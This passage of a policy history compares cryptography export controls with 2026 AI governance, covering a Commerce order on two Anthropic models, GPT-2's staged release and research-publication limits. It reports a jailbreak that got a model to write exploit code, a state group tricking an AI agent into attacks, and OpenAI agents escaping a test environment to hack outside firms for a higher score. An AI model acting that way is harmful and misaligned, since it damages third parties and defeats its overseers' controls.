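She points out that companies quickly adopted SSL, which protected transactions, while the big email providers never made PGP a standard feature. PGP would have stopped the providers themselves from reading the messages. She also suggests that the government was able to give up on controlling encryption because it could get the data from the companies instead, although she says she has no hard proof of this.

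In a reply on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein asks how the export controls could have prevented any of this. He points out that online shopping grew under the controls, and that credit agencies and marketing firms were compiling computer files on Americans in the 1960s. Telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. Facebook became enormous without encrypting its users' connections, so it is hard to see how keeping encryption weak would have stopped it.

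He also denies that the campaigners thought only about the government. His own lawyers told the court in 1995 that people needed encryption to protect themselves from criminals too. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, written by the programmer Eric Hughes in 1993, warned against expecting privacy from corporations.

Bernstein is more convincing about causes, because Whittaker does not show that corporate surveillance required strong encryption. But her point about who decides how to use encryption still holds, and his example of Facebook seems to support it. As of 2010, the company had always been free to encrypt those connections, but its users could not do it themselves.

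## The 2026 export order on two AI models

A company that runs an online service controls what people can do with it, so a government that can give the company orders can restrict all of its users at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

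### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 was the same underlying model, only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

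A week earlier, on 2 June, the White House had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to work with the government on releasing advanced models. Anthropic had already shown the government the model before release and spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with American and British officials and private firms.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed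 available.

The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent it, but six days later *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reported that there was still no official explanation. The public account of what triggered the order comes from Anthropic and the press. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

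By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it then tried the same tasks on weaker models, including some from other companies, and that many found the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* quotes an open letter in which more than 100 experts also argued that the models were not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities.

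On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to disclose the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He had decided that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He did not exempt anyone from the rule on Fable 5, so for a few days selected organisations could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if the government trusted those organisations more than it trusted the safeguards.

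On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also released the company from the rule on foreigners inside the United States. Fable became available again on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic said that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it would also block harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research.

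Anthropic restored Mythos to only some of its earlier users, a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and said it was coordinating with officials on adding others at home and abroad. The government thus kept some influence over who could use Mythos after dropping the legal requirement.

### How one letter could do this

Most licence requirements under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are in published lists that apply to every exporter. Officials can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which binds the company without public notice. In April 2025 Commerce used one to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chips to China. According to an article in the National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's financial filing, in which the company reported a $5.5 billion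 charge.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers that Commerce claimed in the Anthropic letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the EAR lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

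The lawyers thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second claim some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person in the world. Used this way, a provision about Chinese and Russian spies required a licence for a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own offices.

The order covered the engineer because of the rule on deemed exports. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, much as ITAR did in 1977 when the speakers at Cornell were deciding whether to give their talks. The rule is very hard to follow with an online model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that if a firm's internal software automatically passes foreign employees' requests to the model, the firm might make a deemed export without any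 of them logging in.

It was also doubtful that using Fable counted as receiving an export. A user sends a request to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer is sent back. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, Commerce had told companies that letting people use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce's own export bureau had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed such a law. This weakens the government's position, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a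 power that an agency arguably already has.

Commerce also had to treat the model as "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify the other item. (The definition in the EAR does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have meant this kind.)

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says that the government's power to control intangible code has been settled since the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, and that the new part is applying rules about discrete transfers to a service that runs continuously. It is right about what is new, but it overstates how settled the government's power is, because the surviving appeals court ruling left open how far that power extends.

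Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the Commerce Department's statutory authority. The department withdrew the licence requirement before the end of the month, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

### Model weights and published material

The government already had a rule on model weights, which it did not use against Anthropic. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not release them, to its export control list. Exporting these weights anywhere required a licence, which officials would refuse by default for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a facility built around American AI chips.

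The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding this rule, but it only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, so worldwide controls on closed weights were formally in force, though not enforced, during the Anthropic dispute. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the 2025 announcement was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

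Commerce finally rescinded the 2025 rule in a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, the date given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This presumably removed the entry on weights too. The new regulation targets Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns chips and servers. The regulation is the first published rule to include the department's claim to control remote use, but it does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to an American model has received an export.

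Even the 2025 rule did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. The EAR generally exclude unclassified technology and software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without limits on who may pass it on. This is both because a licence cannot recall a file that people all over the world have already copied, and because requiring permission to publish would be a prior restraint, which raises a constitutional problem.

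The exclusion protects publishers only as long as the government keeps it in place. When the Commerce Department took over the licensing of encryption exports at the end of 1996, it withheld the exclusion from encryption software, and Bernstein challenged that decision in court. The department could try to withhold the exclusion from model weights too.

For now, the exclusion for published weights has the odd effect of giving the government the most legal power over models that are already under somebody's control. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, yet one letter from Commerce can stop its whole business. If the company published the weights, nobody could supervise their use, and export law would mostly cease to apply. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to escape export law.

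### Are weights speech?

If the government did require a licence to publish weights, a developer could argue that they are speech. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing advanced models, make a good case that they are not. Engineers write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, so courts would probably protect those. Nobody writes weights. A training program produces them, there may be trillions, and no engineer explains an idea to a colleague by reading them out. They are instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, and not to the source code that Bernstein wanted to publish. (They cite the withdrawn 1999 opinion in his case, which is weak authority, but the comparison is reasonable without it.)

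The opposing argument could begin with Junger's appeal, in which the judges refused to deny protection to code merely because it performs a function. People's inability to read weights can't matter much either, since people can't read the data on a music CD, and nobody thinks the government may license CDs. The obvious reply is that a musician composed the song on the CD, while no one composed the weights to carry a message. A developer might answer that it chose the training data and trained the model to respond in a certain way, and that the model's purpose is to produce language. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that the functional and expressive parts of such a model may be impossible to separate.

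A stronger argument probably concerns the people who use the model. The Supreme Court has protected the right to receive foreign propaganda because of its value to the reader, regardless of the propagandist's rights. It has also protected spending that amplifies political speech. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that a person produces with an AI model, as an extension of that person's own speech. If they are right, a government that takes the model away restricts what the model's users can say, even if the weights are only a machine part. This argument would apply to Fable's customers as well as to people who download open weights.

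A challenge to the order might still fail. In June 2026 the government was worried about computer intrusions and was not trying to suppress anyone's opinions. A court that accepted this would apply the test for rules with a neutral aim, which is easier for the government to meet and which defeated Karn. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which judges let the government regulate software because of what the software did, whether or not they thought it was speech. In 2008, for example, a court upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. If a judge decided instead that the order restricted particular content, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could do this when the risk is that AI will help someone make biological weapons, but that some judges would find the risk of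 losing control over AI too abstract.

The procedure might matter more than either argument. A licensing scheme for speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The Anthropic order would do badly on clear standards, because companies had no published standard for how well a model had to resist jailbreaks before they could offer it to foreigners.

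### Why Anthropic complied and the engineers did not

In 1977 the engineers' society IEEE had three months to consider Joseph Meyer's letter and held its symposium anyway, while Anthropic obeyed the 2026 order within hours. The main reason for the difference is surely that Meyer wrote as a private member of the society, whereas Anthropic had a direct order from a cabinet secretary. The law was doubtful in both cases, but the engineers had to guess whether anyone would ever enforce a vague rule, and Anthropic could be fairly sure that someone would.

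The two also had different things to lose. A conference talk is over in an hour, and the government can't take back what the audience heard. Anthropic would have had to defy the order continuously, with every foreign customer a possible violation. It was already in a legal fight with the government. In February the President had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A court blocked parts of that action a month later.

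Anthropic could also offer to retrain a classifier, whereas a mathematician can't change a theorem to satisfy the NSA. Negotiation got Fable back in less than three weeks, while Karn and Bernstein spent years in court, so bargaining was the sensible choice for Anthropic even if it would eventually have won a lawsuit.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop all companies from releasing advanced models. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. George Davida and David Kahn would not have conceded such a power over cryptography in 1980.

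When a company complies quickly, the legal questions stay open for everyone else. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. According to the National Law Review article, OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers. *License to model* (2026), by lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks how voluntary the review of new models can be when the government had just imposed export controls on a company that took part in it.

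### The case for the order

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress on 14 July. He said it rested on national security concerns and was a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

A better defence is that officials had to decide before they could know how serious the jailbreak was. Fable and Mythos were the same model, so a jailbreak that got past all the safeguards would have given the public one of the best hacking tools in existence. There was already evidence of the danger. *Sovereign by necessity* describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked one of Anthropic's own AI agents into attacking about thirty organisations and doing an estimated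 80–90% of the tactical work. The government could also reverse its decision if it turned out to be wrong. Customers got their service back after nineteen days, but nobody can recall an attack tool once it is in circulation.

This justifies a short pause better than an export control. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the order as written did not address domestic misuse. It stopped such misuse only because Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones. The government could have asked the company to suspend Fable for everyone while they examined the report together, which is roughly what happened.

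The pause also harmed security. In their open letter, the experts complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", who use them to find flaws before attackers do. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. At a summit lunch that month with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch models off overnight, it would hurt the American companies as well as the economies that relied on them.

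### Could it have lasted?

Even a justified control achieves little if foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written before the order, argues that no single country is likely to contain the spread of open-weight models, because people can copy them across borders and run them without a provider. Restrictions may then push users towards systems that nobody monitors.

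Chinese companies were publishing strong models at the time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in mid-June, while Fable was switched off. American government testers later judged it comparable overall to a US model that was about six months old. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability, and *Sovereign by necessity* gives the results:

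| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that the model exploited to run code of its choice | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have had access to less of it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

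These results only partly support the critics. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was probably useless from the first day against the behaviour that Amazon reported, because other models, including an earlier Kimi model, could reproduce the exploit. But foreigners had no equal substitute in July 2026 for the abilities that made Mythos unusual. An export control could have kept those abilities from them for a while, perhaps six to eight months, which is how far the American testers thought the best Chinese models trailed.

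A delay of that length has some value if defenders use it to repair their software. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which began three days before the government intervened, was meant to give them that head start. The order interrupted the release for fourteen days, until the letter of 26 June restored access for some defenders.

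## Limits on publication in AI research, 2018 to 2026

The June 2026 order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from publishing research. So far, the companies that do the research have made most of the decisions to withhold it. In a well-documented early case, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019.

### GPT-2

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had learned to predict the next word by training on the text of eight million web pages, so it could continue any passage a user gave it. At its best it stayed coherent for a page or more, but it failed about half the time even on familiar topics and sometimes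 described fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper on the method and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. Readers of the paper still had to train a model themselves, whereas a published cipher gives readers everything they need to use it. OpenAI accepted that some readers could train one, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

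Researchers disagreed about the decision. The online magazine The Gradient ran a plea for OpenAI to publish the model. It also ran *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release but did not claim to know the right answer.

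EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Academics made much the same complaint about the NSA in 1980. OpenAI could answer the complaint more easily than the NSA could, because it was free to let outsiders examine the full model. By August it had agreements with four research organisations to examine it.

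In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions as it learned more about the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of the versions:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers) | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
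| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The full model scored only slightly higher than the version released in August, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing it.

In August, OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a model with more than five times as many parameters. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some developers were deliberately following OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release a large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made the same decision about a similar model of their own.

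This restraint lasted only until a group at Brown University rebuilt the full model and put the weights online, some time between August and November. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Replicating it was evidently not very difficult, partly because OpenAI had published the method.

In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay doesn't deserve much credit for this. OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably, so GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

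The nine months were more useful for measurement. OpenAI had estimated that a program for detecting machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and learned that its own detected about 95% of GPT-2's output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the whole experiment. According to MIT Technology Review, the company concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating.

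Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, American companies have more often restricted access to their models than released them in full. Anyone could eventually download GPT-2, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public only as an online service. The companies that now publish the weights of models near the frontier are mostly Chinese, and those models are far more capable than GPT-2, which OpenAI hesitated to release.

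### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A company that keeps a training method secret may be protecting the public or its profits, and outsiders usually can't tell which. This was already a problem in 2019, when OpenAI found it difficult to talk to the groups that had replicated GPT-2 because it meant "talking candidly about proprietary systems". Those groups hadn't published their full models either, but some may have been thinking about competitors rather than fake news.

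A rough test of a company's motives for restraint is whether it gives anything up. Keeping weights and methods secret is usually good for business, so it is weak evidence of motive. But Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos 5 to a few organisations.

Pausing training is also expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI no doubt also had its reputation in mind, but the pause seems unlikely to have been a way of beating competitors.

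Other positions serve both security and commercial interests. Willison (2026) describes an open letter that summer in defence of open-weight models, which Anthropic did not sign. In a statement three days later, the company denied ever advocating a ban on such models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation could help a hostile government, and it also lets a competitor offer a similar product without paying for the research.

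Decisions about papers are harder to observe than decisions about models. Customers notice when a company withdraws a model, and the Patent Office counts its secrecy orders every year, but no law requires a company to say how many papers it has held back or why. The company can also use results it doesn't publish. If its researchers find a cheaper way to train models, withholding the method slows rivals while the company uses it to build its next model. Commercial secrecy may therefore keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it doesn't slow the companies most likely to develop them.

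### Conferences and sanctions

The academic conference NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. But it also requires them to give enough information, which can include a model's weights, for others to reproduce their results. An author who wanted to withhold a dangerous method would have trouble satisfying both rules.

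The government has affected conferences and journals mainly through sanctions and export controls, which limit who may take part. In May 2019 it placed export controls on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates. The IEEE, the engineers' society that held its symposium in 1977 despite Joseph Meyer's warning, was more cautious this time. According to its own account in IEEE Spectrum, it asked volunteers to stop involving Huawei's employees in confidential peer review while it sought clarification from the government. The government answered on 31 May, and the IEEE lifted the restriction at once. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that the society had wanted to protect them from legal risk, including "significant penalties".

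NeurIPS made a similar mistake in March 2026. Its new handbook linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the organisers released the handbook on 23 March and apologised on 27 March.

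The NeurIPS sanctions policy did some damage in the four days before the conference corrected it. Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review although the policy did not affect her. She welcomed the correction but still disliked that academic publishing was "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

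The IEEE and NeurIPS both at first excluded more people than the law required, apparently because they feared penalties. Vague export rules had a similar effect on some cryptographers in the 1970s. But neither organisation's policy concerned the content of papers.

### Proposals for government control

A few writers have considered how the government could control that content. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, a study from the University of Oxford, ranked ten ways for the US government to influence AI on national security grounds. They made no recommendations. They thought research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls were the likeliest, and put the tools that act directly on publication in the lower half of the list:

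| Tool | How likely, as of 2021 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders | Possibly in use in isolated cases; wide use highly unlikely outside a crisis | They cover only patent applications, and AI researchers post new work online almost instantly |
| Voluntary screening of papers | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns | Few researchers would take part, and the field is too large |
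| A born-secret rule | Very unlikely without such a rise | Many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional |

The objection that the field is too large to review is strong for academic research. American cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982. NeurIPS alone received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, or about 59 a day, and an official who read only the abstracts would soon fall behind. The objection is much weaker for companies, because only a handful train the largest models and they already decide what their staff may publish. Officials could ask those companies for sensitive drafts without involving the rest of the field. They would, however, miss any breakthrough made elsewhere.

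In 2021 Fischer and colleagues saw no obvious motive for the government to make AI research secret from the moment it was created. In 2025 Mark and Scher compared AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science, and considered a law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research, even if private scientists had done it. Their motive was to keep the research from malicious users and rival countries, and to prevent anyone from building an AI system that people could not control.

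Nuclear physicists set a precedent for limiting publication in AI research when they began withholding papers before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues started holding back papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows down neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the graphite paper worked about as well as it could have, but that depended on the German scientists' mistake.

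Mark and Scher also suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep atomic weapons out of the hands of terrorists. But they acknowledge that much of the basic science was public before the war and that building a bomb takes a lot of infrastructure. The difficulty of making bomb material could explain most of that success.

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to classifying private AI research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such classification as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The threat from a single paper would rarely be direct or immediate, because someone would have to combine the paper's ideas with many others, and with thousands of chips, before they endangered anyone. A court might make an exception for an exceptional discovery, but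 a classification system has to cover ordinary ones too. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law first.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and others, would ban some AI research in every participating country. Its writers call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power would not hold without it. The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval above 10^22.

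Improving algorithms are a problem for the proposed treaty. By the estimate used in the proposal, training a model of a given ability takes about a third as many operations each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of the leading AI chips of 2025 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total and could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. One large discovery could shorten the four years considerably. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

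The argument is sound if the trend continues, but a ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power consumption, whereas somebody can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. The proposal would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and describes this as practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The small number of experts would no longer help much if AI systems could do the research themselves. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, and the proposal acknowledges that controlling their use would require more invasive measures.

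### Pacing the Frontier

Concern about automated research also led employees of the leading AI companies to make a request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and was 1,324 by 2 August.

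The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

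*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and lists some of the signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. Thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's calculation, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many employees do no research, so the share among researchers was presumably higher.

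Companies might ask the government for help in slowing down because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may have trouble with antitrust law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed. Some critics suspected a profit motive. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the companies already in front, though the signatories also included people at much smaller firms.

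Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty, made the opposite complaint, calling the letter "softpedaling" because it did not say plainly that AI might wipe out humanity. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentioned would restrain machines much cleverer than people.

In 1980 George Davida and David Kahn opposed the controls that the NSA wanted, whereas the AI employees went to the government themselves. This is partly because Davida thought good ciphers made the country safer, while many of those who signed in 2026 believed their own products might become dangerous to everyone. They also knew more about the danger than the government did.

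The signatories didn't mention publication or offer to let officials read their papers. They worked for companies that could already stop them from publishing, so a government limit on papers would have taken less freedom from most of them than from Davida. The letter is therefore poor evidence that university researchers in AI would accept anything like the voluntary review that cryptographers tried in 1981.

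## What carries over from cryptography to AI

The table compares the main attempts at restraint, from GCHQ's secret discovery in 1970 to the government's review of AI models in 2026.

| Case | Request, and to whom | Legal force | Response | How long the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key methods, from 1970 | GCHQ's staff to keep their discovery secret | Classification | They complied | 27 years, though outsiders had the idea after six |
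| DES design, 1974 | IBM to withhold its design criteria | None | IBM complied | About 16 years, until outsiders published the attack |
| Meyer's letter, 1977 | Speakers at Cornell to get export licences | A private letter citing real rules | The talks went ahead, some with advisers speaking for students | Not at all |
| Secrecy orders, 1978 | Davida and Nicolai's group not to disclose inventions | Fine and prison | They complained in public | Eight weeks; just under six months |
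| Research grants, 1980 | Adleman and Rivest to take NSA money or report sensitive results | Grant conditions | Adleman refused the money; MIT negotiated the clause | A reporting clause stayed in Adleman's grant |
| Review of papers, 1981 | Cryptographers to show the NSA their manuscripts | None | They sent more than 500 by 1988 | At least seven years |
| Secrecy order, 1987 | Feige, Fiat and Shamir not to disclose their method | Fine and prison | Colleagues and a reporter telephoned officials | About two days once the calls began |
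| PGP, 1991–1996 | Zimmermann, over a program he had given away | Criminal investigation | Users copied it abroad | Not at all |
| Source code, to 2000 | Karn, Bernstein and Junger to get export licences | Licence requirement | They sued | Until the rules changed in January 2000 |
| Encryption products, 1992–2000 | Software companies to sell only weak keys abroad | Licence requirement | They complied and lobbied | About eight years, loosening from 1996 |
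| Clipper chip, 1993 | Telephone makers and buyers to adopt key escrow | None | Hardly anyone wanted it | Less than two years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's own decision | None | A university group rebuilt the model | Six to nine months |
| Export order, June 2026 | Anthropic to get a licence for foreign users | Licence requirement | It switched two models off for everyone | 18 days |
| Review of AI models, 2026 | AI companies to show models to the government before release | None on paper | The leading companies cooperated | Still in place in November 2026 |

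Restraint lasted longest inside organisations and failed once work was public. GCHQ and IBM could keep their own staff quiet for decades, but nobody could get PGP back from the people who had copied it. Finished products fell between these cases. Software companies obeyed the export limits for years because they had something to sell and officials could locate them.

A restraint's legal force was a poor guide to how long it lasted. IBM kept its design criteria secret because the NSA asked, while orders backed by the threat of prison lasted only weeks or months against professors and inventors who complained to newspapers. What the recipient would lose by refusing probably mattered more. IBM had a worldwide business to protect, while Davida, one of the professors, mostly wanted to get on with his research.

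Keeping a secret is also different from benefiting from it, since GCHQ's was worth little after 1976.

The table probably makes secrecy orders look weaker than they are. Historians write about the orders that inventors fought in public, but more than 6,000 others were in force in 2024 and drew little outside attention.

### A small field, a competent agency and few objections

In 1982 Wallerstein named three conditions that had made voluntary review of cryptography papers workable, and doubted that they held in other sciences. AI research papers fall far short of at least one of these conditions, though the most advanced AI models come closer to meeting them.

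| Condition | Cryptography, 1982 | AI research papers | The most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small field | A few dozen researchers, under 100 papers a year | More than 21,500 submissions to one conference, NeurIPS, in 2025 | A handful of American companies, plus Chinese ones |
| One competent agency that uses the technology | The NSA | No obvious candidate | The NSA has a central role, but its expertise covers only some of the risks |
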